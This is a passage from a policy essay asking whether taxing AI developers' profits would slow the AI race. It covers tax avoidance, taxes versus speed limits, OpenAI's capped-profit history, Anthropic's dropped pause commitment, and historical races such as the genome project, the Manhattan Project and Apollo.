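The usual reply is that developers can't easily escape a tax, because customers, chips and capital are concentrated in a few places. This argument is stronger for some taxes than for others.

A country can tax sales to its own customers wherever the seller is based, so a developer couldn't avoid the tax by moving its laboratory abroad. But Windfall Trust reports that Google earns less than half of its revenue in the United States. If the AI prize were divided similarly, a 50 percent American tax of this kind would shrink the whole prize by less than 25 percent. Europe and other large markets would have to adopt the tax too to shrink it much further. Even then, a Chinese developer could sell at home without paying the tax, and a developer that gave its models away would have no sales to tax.

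Chips are the strongest part of the reply, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use. A government could collect a levy when chips leave the factory or cross a border, and Ramzanali lists an AI chip tariff or export fee as one option. But a tariff on chips entering the United States would encourage companies to build data centres elsewhere. Faivre and Cen make the same point about taxes on data centres' electricity, which might lead companies to move their computing abroad. A levy at the factory would avoid that problem, but it would tax computing power rather than profit, and it would miss chips that China makes for itself.

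Capital is the easiest of the three to move. Anthropic and SpaceX sold their shares in New York, but the investors who bought them can also buy shares in a foreign company. Sanders's tax is harder to avoid than most because it takes half of a company's shares, so booking profits abroad doesn't reduce it, and his bill has rules against moving offshore. But investors who expected another such tax could still start the next company in another country.

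So the United States could probably slow today's leading developers by itself for a while. If Chinese models are about four months behind, as Doctorow estimated, they would soon catch up and take the lead. Progress might then be slower than it is today, because Chinese developers would no longer have a better American model to learn from, and DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's main problem is getting advanced chips. A national tax might therefore slow AI development for more than four months, but nobody knows how much longer.

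### A tax or a speed limit

Governments could instead limit speed directly, for example by making Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days compulsory. A tax changes how much developers gain by hurrying but lets each of them choose its own pace.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a tax is better than a limit, and when it is worse, if a regulator doesn't know companies' costs. A tax is better when the cost of complying rises steeply, because companies can pay it instead of making ruinous cuts. If the harm rises steeply, a limit is better, because a wrong guess about how companies will respond to a tax could be disastrous. So if going slightly too fast in AI development could cause a catastrophe, a limit is better by Weitzman's reasoning. Going by the drug studies, halving the financial reward could reduce research by 15 percent or by 50, so a guess about companies' response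 might be badly wrong.

A limit also slows a founder who wants power or a researcher who wants credit as much as it slows an investor who wants profit, and a treaty could apply it to government laboratories. In Gan's calculations, a common rule gained far more time than taking away two thirds of the prize.

Gordon and Patel identify another problem with relying on taxes. A tax that greatly reduces AI development leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. They think a tax on windfall profits would not discourage AI use, because a true windfall is more than companies needed to justify the investment. That reasoning fits a company that gets lucky better than it fits a race, where developers compete for the enormous profit and spend more when it is larger.

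Taxes have practical advantages over a speed limit. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file taxes and governments already know how to audit them. The US Congress can also pass major tax laws by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while other laws often need a larger majority in the Senate. A speed limit would need a new law, a definition of speed and inspectors who can check training runs. It would have to cover training as well as releases.

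A limit also leaves the prize intact, so every developer still has a reason to cheat. In Gan's model, a laboratory that secretly finished a month early would gain 2.75 percent of everything it expected to receive, before counting the extra danger. If a tax took two thirds of the prize, it would gain only 1.5 percent. The tax would make the limit easier to enforce, and its revenue could pay for enforcement, as Faivre and Cen suggest for AI oversight generally. At the House bill's 3 percent rate, a tax on half a year of Anthropic's sales would pay about 1,200 inspectors $400,000 each for a year.

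## What happened when profit was limited or absent

OpenAI comes closest to an experiment with profit in AI. For a little over three years it had no investors. It then had investors whose returns it capped, and since October 2025 it has had ordinary shareholders. Comparing the three periods avoids some of the differences between developers. But the cost of frontier research rose enormously over the same years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of profit.

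| | 2015–2019 | 2019–2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investors could earn | No investors | A maximum negotiated with each one | No limit |
| Non-profit's share | Owned everything | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares at the start |
| Money | $137 million in cash donations | About $13 billion from Microsoft by early 2023 | OpenAI expects to need hundreds of billions |
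| Products | None | First product in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 | ChatGPT and many others |

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) called itself “unconstrained by a need to generate financial return”. It promised to share any patents with the world and strongly encouraged its researchers to publish. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) later wrote that its founders at first thought progress would depend more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers.

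OpenAI's founders were in a hurry even though it was a non-profit. Not For Private Gain records a 2015 message in which Altman hoped that someone other than Google would build AI first and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In 2017 Musk asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that this would be the most impressive thing in the history of AI so far. A Microsoft executive thought the cost ruled out the deal, and OpenAI bought the computing power from Google instead. GeekWire found the Microsoft exchanges in court exhibits that Musk's side had selected, so they are only part of the record. They suggest that the non-profit wanted to move faster than its funds allowed.

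### A cap of 100 times the investment

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company that could take investors' money but would be controlled by the non-profit. OpenAI said it needed to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and had decided to grow much faster than it had planned. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI would negotiate a separate cap with each later investor and expected those caps to be lower. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit.

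OpenAI also tried to protect its mission by letting only a minority of the non-profit's directors hold a financial stake and barring those directors from votes where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. It said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

The cap worked like a 100 percent tax with a very high threshold. Whether such a tax affects anyone's decisions depends on what they think might happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone invests $10 million and expects these results:

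| Outcome | Chance | Payout without a cap | Payout with a cap of 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary success | 9% | $200 million | $200 million |
| Enormous success | 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Average | | $118 million | $28 million |

The cap removes about three quarters of the expected payout. If hurrying would raise the chance of enormous success from 1 to 2 percent by making failure less likely, then hurrying is worth $100 million to the investor without the cap and $10 million with it. But an investor who thinks enormous success is impossible has just as much reason to hurry with the cap as without it.

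In July 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap on Microsoft's return from OpenAI was larger than 90 percent of public companies, so she was “not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic”. She also expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from its cloud business, Azure, where the cap did not apply, than from its capped return.

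OpenAI expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and employees. People who believed this should have seen the cap as a serious limit. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used economic estimates of AGI's value to put OpenAI's possible worth at $30.9 trillion. Under its cap, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that.

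### When the cap began to matter

Later caps were much tighter. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as “single digits now”, apparently for new investors, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft invested about $13 billion and targeted a return of $92 billion, roughly seven times its money, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). By comparison, the University of Michigan, which invested $20 million before ChatGPT existed, could receive $2 billion, or 100 times its money, according to The Next Web.

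David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay everyone their maximum. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that these caps were also due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. One rise would have brought the total to $330 billion. When OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, its non-profit's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If OpenAI could have turned that value into cash, it could have paid investors up to their caps and had about $170 billion left. This estimate is rough because it omits anyone who invested on separate terms after the 2023 agreement.

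OpenAI's profit cap probably had little effect in 2019, when most people would have thought it far-fetched that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion, but it would probably have had a much larger effect by the time OpenAI removed it.

The annual rise was meant to keep investors happy, but it might also have given the non-profit in charge a financial reason to go faster. Investors who were sure of reaching their caps eventually would have had less reason to hurry, since they would have earned 20 percent for each year they waited. The non-profit would have lost from the delay, because investors had to be paid first and a year's rise on $275 billion is $55 billion.

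### Investors without votes

The cap also did not reduce OpenAI's need for money. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license its technology only to fund its work on AGI, and would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission. By 2020 OpenAI had to show investors that it could earn revenue before reaching AGI, so it built its first product. In 2021 Altman told Microsoft that he would like “to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can”.

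The pressure became more specific in 2022. Murati testified that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and two of its directors learned about it from Twitter. When Altman asked Nadella the following January when to start charging for it, Nadella answered that sooner was best, so capping investors' returns had not removed the pressure to earn them quickly.

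Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's non-profit board, but it had supplied 85 percent of the investors' money, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions such as a change of structure. Its influence became clearer in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Within a day, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary and offered to hire him and any staff who left. It estimated the cost at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, testified that the offer “changed the calculus”. The board reinstated him within days.

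The directors had complained mainly about Altman's honesty, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a non-profit board ordered a company to slow down. But such a board would have to consider the same threat, because staff might leave for a richer rival if the company stopped.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen said in Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that OpenAI had rushed risky technology to market since November 2023 “far more so than for-profit competitors like Microsoft and Google”. Weissman was campaigning against OpenAI's plans and offered no measurements. If he was right, OpenAI rushed more than these competitors even though its profits were capped, perhaps because it had no other businesses to support it, as they did.

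### Why OpenAI removed the cap

OpenAI gave two main reasons for abandoning the profit cap. In December 2024 it said it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors needed conventional shares at this scale. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published the following May, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it seemed one AGI effort might dominate, but not “in a world of many great AGI companies”.

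Altman's reason makes economic sense when only one developer caps returns, because investors have little incentive to accept a cap if they can buy uncapped shares in a rival. In Gan's model, too, removing one laboratory's interest in the prize had much less effect than removing everyone's. OpenAI's caps may therefore have been a poor test of an industry-wide tax, which investors could not avoid by choosing a different developer.

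OpenAI first planned for its non-profit to give up control of the business and become a shareholder that ran charitable projects. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to keep the non-profit in control. Under the final terms, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

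The Foundation lost its claim to everything above the caps and now shares gains with the other owners in proportion to its stake. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), presents this as an advantage because the better the company does, the more the Foundation will have to give away. It also means the charity would lose money if OpenAI fell behind.

Little more than a year has passed since OpenAI removed its profit cap, and the whole industry has sped up in that time. Nobody can yet tell whether OpenAI is moving faster than it would have with the cap.

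### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has never capped profits in this way, but it tries to limit their influence through how its directors are chosen. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that doesn't fix how much profit it should give up for its mission. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that can elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees could at first choose one of five directors, rising in stages to three. According to Anthropic, their appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, a drug-company executive, joined it.

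This makes it harder for shareholders to dismiss directors who put safety first. It does less to limit pressure from others with a stake in the company's growth. The Harvard Law Review article *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that AI companies must also guard against pressure from employees paid in shares and from the large technology companies whose resources they need. OpenAI's directors faced pressure from both groups in 2023.

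Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments first published in September 2023, is better evidence of how the company behaves under competition. Anthropic committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the policy implied that Anthropic would “temporarily pause training of more powerful models” if it couldn't introduce those safeguards in time.

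Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed the quick tests, but more powerful models had appeared before the slower laboratory trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

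Anthropic's other reason was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, “the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace”, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

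The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for problems. Its much stricter recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that even groups backed by leading states could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone, but it has promised to follow them when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

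Anthropic would be racing if it took fewer precautions because its rivals did. It has reserved the right to do that but hasn't said that it will, and it expects to meet some of the industry recommendations anyway. It removed its promise to pause before the promise had held it back much. It introduced the stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, and it never had to choose between honoring its commitments and matching its rivals' pace.

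The policy did have some success in spreading precautions to rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version, which suggests that companies will sometimes copy a precaution if it doesn't put them at much of a disadvantage.

None of this shows how much profit contributed. A charity that believed it was safer than its competitors could have given the same reasons for dropping the promise, and so could a company that feared losing customers. Either motive can remain even when people who own no shares choose most of the board.

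### The Human Genome Project and Celera

A project with no profit motive may hurry because of a company that has one. The Human Genome Project, which governments and charities funded, began in 1990 and aimed to sequence the full human genome by 2005. It sold nothing, and in 1996 its main laboratories agreed to publish new sequence data within 24 hours.

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years and sell access to its database. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding so that British scientists could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. That October, Collins, Patrinos and colleagues set out a faster American schedule in *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. Five months later the project's leaders moved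 up part of that schedule again.

| | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in 1990 | None | 2005 |
| Plan in October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Plan in March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The Human Genome Project gave up quality to publish sooner. Its draft had more than 150,000 gaps, and only 28 percent of the genome met the standard for finished work. Scientists later improved the draft, as they did the protein structures that Hill and Stein studied, and the 2003 version had fewer than 400 gaps.

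Celera wasn't responsible for all of this acceleration. The previous five-year plan was running out in 1998, so a new one was due anyway. Perkin-Elmer's new sequencing machines were much faster, and the company sold them to both sides. Some of the project's scientists had also proposed a quicker, rougher approach several years earlier. The second change, in March 1999, is the best evidence of a race, because the project's leaders had published a much slower schedule only five months before.

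John Sulston, who led the British work, explained the scientists' motives in his memoir *The Common Thread* (2002, with Georgina Ferry). He feared that a private company would control access to the human genome. The public scientists were hurrying because someone else hoped to profit. A tax heavy enough to deter Celera's investors would probably have slowed the public project too, even though it owed no tax. If the same is true in AI, taxing companies could also slow laboratories that don't care about money.

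The commercial reward turned out to be small. Celera struggled to sell sequence data that its rival gave away, and in 2005 the company stopped selling access and released its data to the public.

### Two races between states

Governments have raced without any commercial prize. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Nobody knew which method of making the explosive material would work, so the project built enormous plants for several methods at once instead of waiting to find out.

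The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any patents. Other contractors earned ordinary fees. DuPont began work on the first reactor in 1943 and had it running in September 1944. It stood to make almost no profit, but it also faced no funding constraint, because the government covered all its costs.

The project is also a rare test of what happens when a rival disappears. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the next month because, as he explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), his reason for taking part had gone. Almost everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told a security hearing in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to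 speed up the project than after Germany surrendered.

By then the scientists had no rival in the race to the bomb and were hurrying to end the war with Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. So a race can create an organisation that finds new reasons to hurry once the original rival has gone. AI companies could likewise keep racing if a tax removed the profit after they had hired the staff and built the data centres.

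The race to the Moon was more purely a contest for prestige. In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President Kennedy began a memo to his vice-president by asking, “Do we have a chance of beating the Soviets”. The historian John Logsdon argues in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2010) that Cold War competition was behind the decision to go. In a recorded private meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the Moon programme mattered because of the Russians and that otherwise “I'm not that interested in space”.

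At its peak, NASA's budget was more than 4 percent of federal spending. The agency's contractors lobbied for the work and profited from it, but no company expected to own the Moon as a result.

In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. Investigators found that NASA and its contractor had filled the cabin with flammable material and pure oxygen, and had fitted a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. NASA then flew no astronauts for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, although it believed the Soviet Union was still trying to reach the Moon first. In August 1968 it began planning to send its second Apollo crew around the Moon, partly because the landing craft was late and partly because of intelligence that Soviet cosmonauts might go first. National rivalry didn't stop NASA from pausing after a visible disaster, but it influenced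 how much risk NASA took afterwards.

The contest also had a clear finish. Congress began cutting NASA's budget before the 1969 landing, and in 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned missions. An AI developer that reaches a milestone has no such reason to stop, because its rivals can still overtake it.

These two cases are strong evidence that states will race for security or prestige, but weak evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI would do without profit, because neither company can pay for its computing power out of taxes. Both cases also come from wartime or the Cold War, when governments could justify almost any expense.

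### The projects nobody calls a race

People remember the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings partly because they were races, so examples like these overstate how often public projects hurry. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to cooperate on fusion energy. The resulting experimental reactor, ITER, belongs to governments that include the United States, Russia and China, and it is still unfinished four decades later. It has no commercial prize and no rival to beat, but nobody can tell from ITER alone which of the two matters more to its pace, or how much of the delay is due to difficult engineering.

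A few chosen cases can't show what percentage of racing is due to profit either. Celera's arrival gave the genome project a rival but also coincided with better machines. OpenAI's profit limits loosened while its costs rose, and by early 2023 Microsoft alone had put in about 95 times as much as donors had given in cash. To measure what profit adds, researchers would need to find developers whose potential profits fell while their funding and competitors stayed the same, but no frontier developer has yet been in that position.
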